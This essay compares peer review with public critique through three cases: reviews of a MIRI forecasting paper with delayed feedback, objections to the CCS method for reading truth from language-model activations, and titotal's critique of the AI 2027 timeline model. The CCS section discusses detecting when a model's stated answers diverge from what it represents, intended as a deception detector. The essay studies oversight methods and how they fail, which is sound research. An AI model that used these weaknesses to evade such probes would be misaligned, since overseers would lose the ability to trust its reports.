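External reviewer 2 also doubted the paper's rigour, complaining of "hand-waving" and asking for tighter proofs, but identified none of the gaps in Lemma 7. The reviewer's specific objections were to an example in section 3 and to Definition 3.

The example is part of an argument that regret, a usual measure of a forecaster's performance, fails as a measure when delays in feedback can grow without limit. Regret is a forecaster's total loss minus that of whichever forecaster on the list did best. In the example, forecasters predict a series of fair coins, the first once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. They learn nothing about a coin until they have finished predicting it. The loss on each prediction is the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

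Since the coins are fair, the best forecast is always 50 percent, which has an expected loss of 0.25 per prediction. The list also includes two gamblers, one who always forecasts heads with certainty and one who always forecasts tails with certainty. When a coin is finished, predictions about it make up over nine tenths of all predictions so far, and one of the gamblers has got every one of them right. That gambler's average loss is therefore below 0.1, so the forecaster who always said 50 percent has a regret of at least 0.15 per prediction. This is true after every coin, however long the series continues.

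External reviewer 2 believed that the 50 percent forecaster's regret would vanish, because regret in a random environment uses expected losses. Each gambler can expect to lose 0.5 per prediction, twice as much as the 50 percent forecaster, so on this measure the forecaster has no regret at all. The disagreement comes down to the order of two operations. After n predictions, at the end of a coin:

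- E[ max (loss of the 50 percent forecaster − loss of another forecaster) ] ≥ 0.15n
- max E[ loss of the 50 percent forecaster − loss of another forecaster ] = 0

Here E is the average over all the ways the coins might land, and max is the largest difference for any forecaster on the list. Under Definition 3, we pick the best forecaster for each way the coins might land and then average. The paper's claim follows from that definition, so it isn't an error by the paper's own standards. But the reviewer still had a point about the motivation. The example gives readers who average first and then pick the best forecaster no reason to change how they measure regret.

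The objection to Definition 3 is weaker. The reviewer said it leaves open which subsequence of predictions to use. In the version now online, the definition starts with a given subsequence and includes it in the symbol for regret, so a reader can apply it to any subsequence. The reviewer also wrote that the paper showed only that its algorithm "terminates in finite time", but the main theorem is about convergence.

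Even so, Soares called the review "quite good" and said he agreed with "pretty much all of it". He may have been referring to its view that the result was a small advance, which he explicitly accepted. The corrected paper still contains the coin example and the argument against regret. An author's general agreement doesn't settle which of a reviewer's claims are right.

The adviser who reviewed this paper did not report the gaps in Lemma 7 either, and thought the proof might be needlessly complicated. In private notes that Open Philanthropy also published, the adviser doubted the main theorem, writing "I don't see how their Theorem 1 could be true", because the outcomes are random. The notes end with the adviser's guess at why it might hold after all. The review doesn't mention this doubt, and describes the convergence as happening "almost-surely", meaning with probability one. The paper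 omits that qualifier from the theorem's statement but includes it in the proof. Perhaps the adviser had corrected the statement in passing and didn't think the correction worth mentioning.

External reviewer 1, who had found the real gaps, also seems to have raised a false alarm. The reviewer asked why the paper didn't use the exponentially weighted average, a standard algorithm that mixes the forecasters' predictions. It weights each forecaster in proportion to exp(−η × past loss), where η sets how fast the algorithm learns. The reviewer thought it "should handle delays as well as any other algorithm".

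Soares replied that the algorithm fails on the paper's own coin example, and a calculation supports him. Suppose the algorithm has received the results of all 1,111 predictions about the first four coins, and the fourth landed heads. The gambler who always says heads has lost at most 111 points, and the 50 percent forecaster has lost 277.75. With η = 0.1, the 50 percent forecaster's weight is at most exp(−16.7) times the gambler's, which is less than one ten-millionth. The algorithm will therefore assign a probability of almost 1 to heads on the next coin, although that coin is fair. EvOp avoids this problem by counting only one prediction per coin.

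One could try to fix the standard algorithm by giving later predictions less weight. This neutralises the gamblers in the original example, but fails if the number of predictions per coin grows fast enough (Section 3). The reviewer had asked for an explanation even if the simpler algorithm didn't work. The paper contains a warning about methods that weight forecasters by their regret, but it doesn't mention this algorithm by name, so the request for more discussion was reasonable even though the reviewer's guess about the algorithm was wrong.

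### What happened to the reviewers' findings

MIRI fixed the proof but doesn't seem to have acted on another criticism from external reviewer 1, that the paper misdescribed earlier research. The paper says that people who had studied delayed feedback, including Joulani, György and Szepesvári, assumed bounded delays. According to the reviewer, a 2013 paper by those three makes no such assumption, and one of its theorems covers unbounded delays that grow more slowly than time. That theorem wouldn't cover the coin example, where delays grow at least in proportion to time, but MIRI's description of the earlier research would still be false if the reviewer is right.

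The reviewer also named a relevant paper by Quanrud and Khashabi that the authors had missed. The corrected version by Garrabrant and colleagues cites it but still says that Joulani and the others assumed bounded delays. Soares' published reply does not address the point. External reviewer 2 knew of no other work on unbounded delays, so could hardly have noticed the problem.

One of the advisers found a mistake outside the papers. In a blog post announcing two of them, Soares had written that the axioms of probability require every provable or disprovable statement to have probability 0 or 1. The adviser pointed out that this applies only to coherent distributions, those whose probabilities respect the logical relations between statements. Soares called this "a good point" and said he had meant coherent distributions. The adviser's form asked mainly about AI safety, so the adviser had not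 been asked to look for this kind of mistake.

The proof gaps had no visible effect on the grant. Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It explained that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risks from AI. It called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The published explanation doesn't mention Lemma 7. MIRI wrote its reply after Open Philanthropy had decided, so the grant did not depend on the correction.

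A journal editor could have required the authors to fix the proof before publication. Here they chose to fix it, perhaps partly because they knew the criticism would be public. On the other hand, the two external reviewers estimated how hard the paper's results would be to reproduce, which the funder wanted to know at least as much as whether each step was valid. External reviewer 2 thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. External reviewer 1, who had examined the proof, thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a formally correct argument.

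### Estimating how many errors remained

The two external reviews of the same paper invite the calculation suggested earlier for the two NeurIPS committees, which estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists call it capture-recapture, because they count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next. As a formula, it is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

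where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that two reviewers found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total.

External reviewer 1 made four objections to the proofs, counting the one about Lemma 8, and external reviewer 2 made two specific objections to other parts of the paper. None appears in both reviews. Since m is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Chapman's version of the formula avoids this by adding one to each count:

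N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (5 × 3) / 1 − 1 = 14.

The estimate that the paper contained about 14 errors is almost meaningless. If it were right, the two experts together would have found 43 percent of the errors (six of 14). An individual detection rate of 4 in 14 would match the 29 percent that *BMJ* referees achieved with planted errors, but only by coincidence.

With four objections from one reviewer and two from reviewer 2, Chapman's formula can give only three estimates of the number of errors: 4 if both of reviewer 2's objections match, 6.5 if one does, and 14 if neither does. With no matches, it would give 14 even if the paper contained a thousand errors. If each reviewer had drawn their objections at random from N equally noticeable errors, the chance of no overlap would be 7 percent for N = 6, 49 percent for N = 14 and 92 percent for N = 100. The lack of overlap is therefore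 some evidence against a very small number of errors, but it sets no upper limit.

The estimate also depends on what one counts as an error:

| How to count the objections | n₁ | n₂ | m | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take all six at face value | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Treat the problems in Lemma 8 as a repeat of those in Lemma 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Drop the objection to Definition 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
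| Drop both of reviewer 2's objections | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Count reviewer 2's general complaint about the proofs as a match | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Add reviewer 1's points about earlier research and the simpler algorithm | 6 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

The row that drops both of reviewer 2's objections is probably closest to the truth about those objections, but it gives the least useful estimate, because when one reviewer has found no genuine errors, the formula returns the number the other found. The last row errs the other way by counting a proposal that fails on the paper's own example. False alarms distort this calculation especially badly because another careful reviewer is unlikely to raise the same one. Each adds to one reviewer's total without adding to the overlap, which raises the estimate of undiscovered errors.

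Even with agreement on what counts, the formula still assumes that finding one error doesn't affect the chance of finding another. This is untrue of Lemma 7, because someone who notices that the proof mishandles one random quantity will start checking the others and will look for the same problem in Lemma 8. The four objections are therefore closer to one discovery with several consequences than to four separate discoveries.

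The formula also assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. External reviewer 1 listed nine works on delayed feedback and knew which theorems about random sequences might repair the proof. External reviewer 2 concentrated on the definitions and on whether the setting was realistic. Dividing the work like this pushes the estimate up, because the reviewers find fewer errors in common than chance would predict, while noticing the same easy errors pushes it down. Two reports on one paper aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

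## Forum comments and conference referees on the same paper

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to answer yes-or-no questions from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of from what it writes. Burns and colleagues posted the paper in December 2022, and ICLR accepted it as a poster for its 2023 conference. Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum argued about it for more than a year. It is therefore a rare AI safety paper that both referees and forum readers examined.

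The paper attracted attention because a model's answers can conflict with what it has learned. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please them may give false answers that they can't recognize as false. A method that reads the model's activations directly might avoid both problems. One forum moderator knew dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction.

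The most damaging criticism came from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research. It cites three earlier critics from the forum, Huben, Roger and Emmons. ICLR publishes its referees' reports on the website OpenReview, but the comparison below doesn't include the reports on the criticized paper, so it can't show which of these objections the referees also raised.

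### How the method works

Burns and colleagues called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One must be true and the other false, but the method gets no information about which is which.

The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. They then subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to remove the difference due to the last word and leave the difference between true and false.

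They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns a text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the text is true. If p₊ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p₋ its output for the "No" text, training minimises the average of

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, the researchers average p₊ and 1 − p₋ and count a result above 0.5 as a yes.

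A probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers to the test questions both as given and reversed, and kept the better score.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its method, CCS, with six models on ten datasets. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on the correct answers. Most of the four-point lead over the models' own answers came from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points ahead. On the other four models, the average lead was under two points.

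Burns and colleagues' central argument for why this should work was that truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If so, a probe that satisfies them is probably tracking truth.

### A year of objections

| Date | Critic | Main objections | Evidence | Response from the paper's authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before acceptance | ICLR referees | Reports missing | | Thanked them for useful feedback |
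| December 2022 | Huben | The probe might find the beliefs of a character the model can imitate, or simply the last word of the text | Argument | Burns answered by email that the method seemed to work in practice |
| March 2023 | Roger | Untrained probes also do well, many different probes work, and the released code has major bugs | New experiments | One author agreed with most of it but disputed some interpretations |
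| May 2023 | Emmons | A standard method does almost as well without the new loss | Argument from the paper's own results | Burns commented on a draft |
| December 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues | Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss, and CCS finds whichever is most prominent | Proof and new experiments | Burns commented on drafts; the March 2024 version keeps the central argument |
| January 2024 | A long review comment on the forum | The paper overstates its results and uses test labels | Argument, citing other people's experiments | None known |

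Burns had raised part of the main objection himself. In a companion post on the forum in December 2022, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, he accepted that CCS might find some other feature that behaves like truth. He expected only a few such features, so that people could check them one by one. Huben thought there could be hundreds, because language models are good at playing roles and each role comes with its own beliefs.

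Huben also doubted that subtracting the averages would remove all trace of the last word. Suppose one of the activations is 1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", but with the wrong sign 5 percent of the time. Its average over the "Yes" texts is 0.9, so subtracting the average leaves 0.1 for most of them and −1.9 for the rest. The average over the "No" texts is −0.9, so subtracting it leaves −0.1 for most of them and 1.9 for the rest. The sign still matches the last word 95 percent of the time.

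A probe that used only this sign would have an average loss of about 0.14, if the wrong signs occur independently. That is lower than 0.2, the best possible loss for a probe that always gives the same output. The sign-only probe would look consistent and confident, but it would answer yes to about nine questions in ten, regardless of their content.

Burns replied that CCS didn't seem to find odd features like this in practice, and Huben was satisfied. Farquhar and colleagues note that Levinstein and Herrmann later reported that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. So a forum reader had noticed a real weakness within weeks, but dropped it after a reassuring reply.

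Roger tested the method on two of the original models. Some of his results supported the paper, such as his finding that a single probe trained on several datasets at once did about as well as separate probes. But probes with random settings and no training also scored well above 50 percent, so comparing CCS with a coin flip made it look better than it was. Roger also trained twenty probes in sequence, each using a different direction in the activations from all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the series, so CCS hadn't found a unique "truth" direction. On new questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, meaning that a constant output would have satisfied the consistency test better.

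Roger had found that removing one particular direction made every probe fail, and concluded that the activations weren't redundant. A commenter disagreed, because removing one direction can also erase a redundant signal. For example, if the activations contain twenty noisy copies of the same number, each copy is a good classifier, but subtracting their average from all of them removes the signal. Roger replied that he had used a narrow definition of redundancy. This exchange is evidence against the view that forum comments rarely engage with details, though it was about a forum post rather than the paper.

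Emmons relied on a table in which Burns and colleagues had compared CCS with simpler methods, and ran no experiments himself. One method was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most. They applied it to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question. PCA was 97 percent as accurate as CCS, and another simple method was 98 percent as accurate. In the March 2024 version of the paper the gap is smaller, with both simpler methods at about 70 percent accuracy and CCS at 71.2 percent. The clever part of the method therefore seemed to be the pairs of opposite texts, with the new loss adding little.

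Emmons added an important qualification, which he credited to Nora Belrose. If X and Y are the scores that a direction gives the "Yes" and "No" texts, PCA looks for the direction with the largest average of

(X − Y)² = X² + Y² − 2XY

This is large when both scores are far from zero and have opposite signs. For example, it is 4 when X = 1 and Y = −1, but 0 when X = Y = 1. PCA therefore also rewards confidence and consistency, although nobody designed it to. Emmons had shown that the new loss was unnecessary, but consistency could still matter.

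### The proof and the bananas

Farquhar and colleagues' theorem has a very short proof. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant, let p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if a question has the property, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero. Yet the probe's output is yes for exactly the questions that have the property.

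Truth is one such property. But a typical training set in the original paper had 600 questions, and each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to divide them into two groups gives zero loss.

Real probes don't output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version of their result that covers any probe. For each pair of texts where the probe's answer differs from the property they want, they replace both outputs p with 1 − p. The changed probe follows the property and has the same loss. For this version they first had to correct the original loss, which penalised a probe more for calling both texts true than for calling both false.

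Neither theorem shows that CCS will find an irrelevant property. The model might not represent it, or the probe might be too simple to pick it out. The team therefore ran experiments on three models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

They began with film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. With an ordinary prompt, CCS usually gave the right answer. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of its probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". PCA and a standard clustering method also picked up the added words.

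Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the next test used a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. The effect was harder to produce in a model trained further to follow instructions, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's view several times.

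In a subtler version, the task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's answer for companies and the correct answer for other topics. PCA usually identified companies correctly. Burns and colleagues had trained ten probes each time and used the one with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all fifty of theirs. The original procedure might therefore have produced Alice's answers more often or less often than these results suggest.

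The banana result puzzled a reader on the Alignment Forum. A probe that only detects "Banana" gives the same output for both texts in a pair, because both end in the same added word. The outputs then add up to 0 or 2, so the loss is high. One of the paper's authors explained that the probe must detect a combination, with a high output for "positive" followed by "Shed" and for "negative" followed by "Banana". A linear probe can do this only if the model already represents that combination separately. The reader was surprised that models would do so in general. The author replied that the team had made plots showing it but hadn't included them in the paper, and that the general claim was speculation. The objection exposed a missing step in the explanation but didn't overturn the result.

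Farquhar and colleagues also present some of their results misleadingly. Their abstract states that existing unsupervised methods "do not discover knowledge", but in their own experiments these methods often found the correct answers when the prompts contained no distraction. They showed that nothing in the method guarantees this. They also wrote that PCA ignores the consistency of truth "entirely", and treated its agreement with CCS as a sign that very different methods fail in similar ways. But a calculation in Emmons's post, which they cite, shows that PCA on these pairs does reward consistency. The theorems and the banana experiment don't depend on this mistake, but it weakens their case for extending the results to future methods.

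### Where the method stands

The DeepMind team originally wanted to use CCS to build a deception detector. By the end of 2023, they were over 95 percent confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help align AI systems, and about 70 percent confident that the same was true of similar consistency-based methods.

Other researchers tried to improve CCS. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used the logic of "and" statements to work out which way round a probe should go without using labels. A software library containing CCS and an improved version of it passed journal review in October 2025. But the theorem still applies to the original loss, so in 2026 there is no more reason than before to assume that the direction CCS finds represents what a model believes.

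Researchers still pursue the broader goal. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then train the model on them. This method requires more of the answers than CCS did, but it could still have a similar problem, since answers based on some other prominent feature might also be easy to predict from one another.

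### Which objections found errors

The bugs in the released code are the clearest errors. Roger called them major and advised people to use other versions. It isn't clear whether the bugs affected any published figure.

The central argument also contains an error. Even if truth always satisfies the consistency test, it doesn't follow that whatever satisfies the test is probably truth. Burns and colleagues had no evidence that other features satisfying the test were rare, and the experiments with Alice found one that the probe preferred. The error remains even though they wrote "likely" and the theorem covers properties a model may not represent.

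Three other objections concern overclaiming:

- The abstract describes the method as "purely unsupervised", but the researchers used the test labels to decide which way round each probe should go. They disclosed this in the paper. On 400 test questions, it would raise a coin-flipper's average score from 50 to about 52 percent.
- The abstract also claims that CCS stays accurate when prompts encourage wrong answers. Huben noticed that only one model's own answers had become much worse under these prompts, so there was little for CCS to resist elsewhere. A footnote adds that examples with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may simply have found the prompts unfamiliar.
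- In an earlier version of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a caption described the method as "only leveraging the consistency of truth". The pairs of opposite texts were doing most of the work.

The March 2024 version no longer has that phrase in the caption. A referee or a forum reader may have objected to it, or the authors may have changed their minds. Without a record of the reasons, we can't tell which of these led to the change.

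Huben complained that 71 percent accuracy is too low for safety, but nobody had claimed it was high enough, so he hadn't identified an error. His worry about role-playing was reasonable, but it was a prediction about future models, so the paper couldn't have settled it. The missing comparison with untrained probes was a real gap, but trained probes still beat untrained ones.

The long review comment of January 2024 sorted out these claims well. Its author spent about eight hours on it, half of them rereading earlier work, which is more time than many referees have for a paper. But the author also admitted to not having fully worked through the proofs by Farquhar and colleagues, the shorter of which takes only a few lines. The comment came after the refutation and relied on it, so it doesn't count as an independent discovery of the flaw.

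### Readers who come at different times

The referees let through a paper with a flawed central argument, but this case doesn't show that the forum is better at reviewing. The referees read the paper first and had no follow-up experiments to draw on, while the forum's critics had chosen it because they were interested in it and knew the subject.

A group of readers can find more flaws than another simply because it has more time. Suppose two groups each have a 10 percent chance per month of finding a particular flaw. If one group has a month and the other has twelve, the second group's chance of finding it rises to 72 percent (1 − 0.9¹²). Someone comparing only the totals would think the second group was seven times better.

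One way to reduce this problem is to apply the same cutoff date to both. By the end of December 2022, the forum had Huben's arguments and Burns's own caveat, but none of the experiments or proofs in the table. If describing a possible error counts as catching it, Burns caught the main error himself in the first month, but if catching it requires a demonstration, that came a year later.

It is also unclear which mechanism should get credit for that demonstration. Farquhar and colleagues were researchers trying to use the method, and they published their refutation as a research paper. They thanked Burns, Roger and Emmons for comments, so the forum discussion probably helped, but a forum reader could not have run their experiments in an hour. Counting their paper as a forum comment would greatly overstate how well the forum's comments found errors.

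A fairer test of the referees would include only flaws they could have found from the manuscript. They couldn't have found Roger's code bugs that way, but Emmons's point was visible in one of the paper's tables. The theorem could be proved from the formula for the loss alone, but according to Farquhar and colleagues, none of the earlier critics had proved it either.

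## Public critique: the errors in the AI 2027 timeline model

On 3 April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story was not peer reviewed. It came with five research supplements and some simulation code, and one supplement predicted when AI would outdo human programmers. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as that forecast itself, and the group eventually corrected its model.

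The story rested only partly on the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, says that the team wrote the story and the model in parallel. He first picked 2027 because it was his median estimate, based partly on a crude early version of the model. Later modelling moved his median to 2028 before publication, but the team kept the story's date and explained in a footnote that their medians were somewhat later.

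### Who had read the forecast

The AI Futures Project says hundreds of people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the text before publication, though some saw only parts of it. Someone involved in the project called the review the most intense round of feedback they had seen for any big piece of writing.

Most of that attention went to the story. Eli Lifland, who built the timeline model with Nikola Jurkovic, estimated that the model got about 5 percent as much effort as the story. The team sent the forecast to everyone who received a later draft of the story, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. The review therefore mostly failed at close reading, the first of the four links.

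The main exception was FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Lifland asked its forecasters to review the model and then added the company as a co-author. He mainly wanted their estimates of the model's parameters and didn't specifically ask about its structure. He says nobody raised the problems titotal later found.

FutureSearch publicly disagreed with the forecast on the day AI 2027 came out. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) argued that superhuman programmers would arrive later because experiments take weeks or months, laboratories may care more about consumer revenue, and governments may intervene. These objections all concern the forecast's assumptions about the world rather than its equations or code.

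### A growth curve that reaches infinity

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when "superhuman coders" will arrive. It defines one as a system that would let a company use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons until the horizon is long enough for such a system. It uses the horizon at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of human work, and Jurkovic at a month and a half.

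The two forecasters gave a probability of 40 to 45 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which the horizon doubles faster and faster. The original write-up, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, specifies that "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". In the central case, the horizon starts at 15 minutes in early 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. The next two doublings take 4.05 and 3.65 months.

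The write-up contained no equation for the curve, so titotal derived one. The first n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This total stays below 45 months however large n is, so the formula gives an infinite horizon around the end of 2028 and complex numbers for later dates.

This also means that the starting value hardly matters. If a work-year is 2,000 hours, reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold takes 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes and 52.1 from 15 nanoseconds.

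| Starting horizon | Months to threshold, constant doubling time | Months to threshold, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

Starting from the absurdly low value delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by eight months on the superexponential curve.

A Reddit user had already tried this in the group's own simulation, and titotal says that experiment prompted a closer look. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because of the runs without superexponential growth.

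One LessWrong commenter objected that horizons below a second make little sense, since METR defines them by how long a task takes a human. A blogger defending the model similarly argued that its behaviour at 15 nanoseconds was irrelevant because it always started at 15 minutes. But the starting horizon also has little effect at realistic values. Halving it to 7.5 minutes delays the superhuman coder by less than a month. Changing the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last has a large effect. At 5 percent, the superhuman coder would be 51 months away, and at 15 percent it would be 28. The original simulation used exactly 10 percent in every superexponential run.

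The choice of curve is harder to settle. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that long tasks become easier to extend, so that going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier for an AI than going from one day to ten. In response, titotal calculated that the curve would take AI from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump. He also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. The data therefore couldn't show which curve was right, and someone convinced by the argument about long tasks can still prefer the one that reaches infinity.

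### The speed-ups and the unused fit

The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. It set the current pace at about 1.1 times the pace without AI help and let this multiplier rise as AI improved. When titotal ran the same equation backwards, he found that it implied progress was about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic estimated in the write-up that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. One reader objected that researchers don't use AI tools until they help, so the multiplier shouldn't fall below one in the past. This explains how the error arose, but the equation still lacked that lower limit.

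The forecast's second method, which its authors preferred, begins with RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. The write-up described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores in order to predict when AI would match the best humans. The code never used this curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand:

| Source of the date | 80 percent range |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve in the write-up | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
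| Lifland's entry in the code | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's entry in the code | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Lifland said the fit had informed these entries. Forecasters may reasonably adjust a fit by judgement, but a reader of the write-up would have thought the simulation relied on the data much more than it did.

The hand-entered dates also conflicted with the rest of the model. In Lifland's central case, AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench after about 1.8 years, with a time horizon of around 2.5 hours. But a horizon that started at 15 minutes and doubled every 4.5 months would be about seven hours by then.

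The critique also had mistakes. It originally called the presentation of the RE-Bench fit a falsehood, partly because titotal thought the write-up had left out the hand-entered dates. The dates were in a table he had overlooked, and he corrected the text and apologised. Lifland, who checked the critique for factual errors before publication, also missed the mistake. The critique also claims that, under the 10 percent rule, going from one-month to two-month tasks is "60% easier" than going from one day to two. There are about five doublings between a day and a month, and 0.9⁵ is 0.59, so the later step is about 60 percent as hard, or 40 percent easier.

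### What the authors accepted

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in a comment. They awarded titotal $500 under their bounty programme and promised several fixes, but continued to disagree on the main modelling questions. Their response to each criticism helps to separate the errors from the rest:

| Criticism | Type | Authors' response |
|---|---|---|
| An argument about release delays supports slower growth, not faster | Error | Agreed to remove it |
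| A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model | Error | Apologised and promised to correct it |
| The RE-Bench dates conflict with the time-horizon trend | Error | Liked the analysis and considered dropping RE-Bench |
| The research speed-up conflicts with Jurkovic's estimate | Error | Had not examined it in depth |
| Growth labelled "exponential" also accelerates, because of the research speed-up | Communication | Promised to clarify |
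| The write-up doesn't make clear that forecasters adjusted the RE-Bench dates | Communication | Promised to clarify |
| The superexponential curve is arbitrary and lacks evidence | Disputed choice | Called the choice "fairly arbitrary" but preferred it to titotal's curve |
| The model relies too much on judgement | Disputed choice | Defended judgement as necessary |

Finding the error in the argument about release delays takes no special knowledge. AI 2027 argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that accounting for this would make growth look more superexponential. But suppose one model waits seven months for release and the next, released a year later, waits only one. The models were ready 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

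The error in the graph was more embarrassing. Its curve made each doubling take 15 percent less time than the last, rather than 10 percent. Lifland said he chose 15 percent so that superhuman coders would arrive at roughly the right time for the story, and that he ran out of time to plot a real simulation. He later compared the graph with simulated runs that reached superhuman coders in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that the graph wasn't representative. People had cited new AI systems as matching the graph, but Lifland said those systems would have been slightly ahead of the prediction on a correct graph.

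His comment first said that the criticisms did not "significantly move our overall median". He later crossed this out and wrote that a significant change was plausible. In its longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project admitted to "a few outright errors". It reported that fixing everything titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved the median of the time-horizon method, with Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. It didn't say how much of this 27-month delay was due to each critic. The LessWrong version, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, says that the group still disagreed with most of titotal's criticisms.

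Lifland had also posted a revised model on the website around 8 June, shortly before the critique appeared. Its medians were 2029 and 2030 for the two methods, and it allowed for uncertainty in the 10 percent. By then titotal had been questioning the team for weeks, and his questions may have partly prompted some of these changes.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point. titotal had criticized the old model's speed-ups, but Lifland and Kokotajlo had put that criticism aside in June. His critique may not have caused the change, but he was right to question the speed-ups.

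Later forecasts became shorter again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, after METR revised its measurements and tested newer systems. AI Futures Project also estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. Neither result shows that the original equations were right, because a model with errors can still give a roughly correct date.

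### Would referees have caught the errors?

The economist Tyler Cowen, who had long argued that warnings about AI doom need traditional peer review, saw the episode as proof that he was right. The blogger who had defended the model replied that the public critique was peer review, and that authors get it by attracting readers. A commenter on the blog sided with Cowen, arguing that an editor would have arranged careful reviews before publication and could have demanded changes, whereas most readers of AI 2027 would never see the critique.

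These claims are counterfactual. Comparing peer review and public critique on a given error requires knowing whether each would have caught it. AI 2027 went straight to the public, so there is evidence only about public critique.

The list of known errors also favours public critics, because most of it comes from one of them, titotal. On those errors, referees could at best match titotal by catching them all, even if they are much better reviewers overall. Showing an advantage for refereeing would require a list of errors that referees would have caught and the public never noticed, and nobody has one.

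Supporting Cowen's claim would require giving the original write-up and code to several panels of referees who had never heard of the critique, letting them work as they normally do, and counting the errors they found. In the medical trials, a single referee found about three in ten planted errors, but those errors were in written reports of clinical trials. Here, a referee could have derived the 45-month limit from one sentence of the write-up, but would have had to open the code to discover that the simulation ignored the RE-Bench fit. The code was only about 300 lines long, but many referees might not have opened it.

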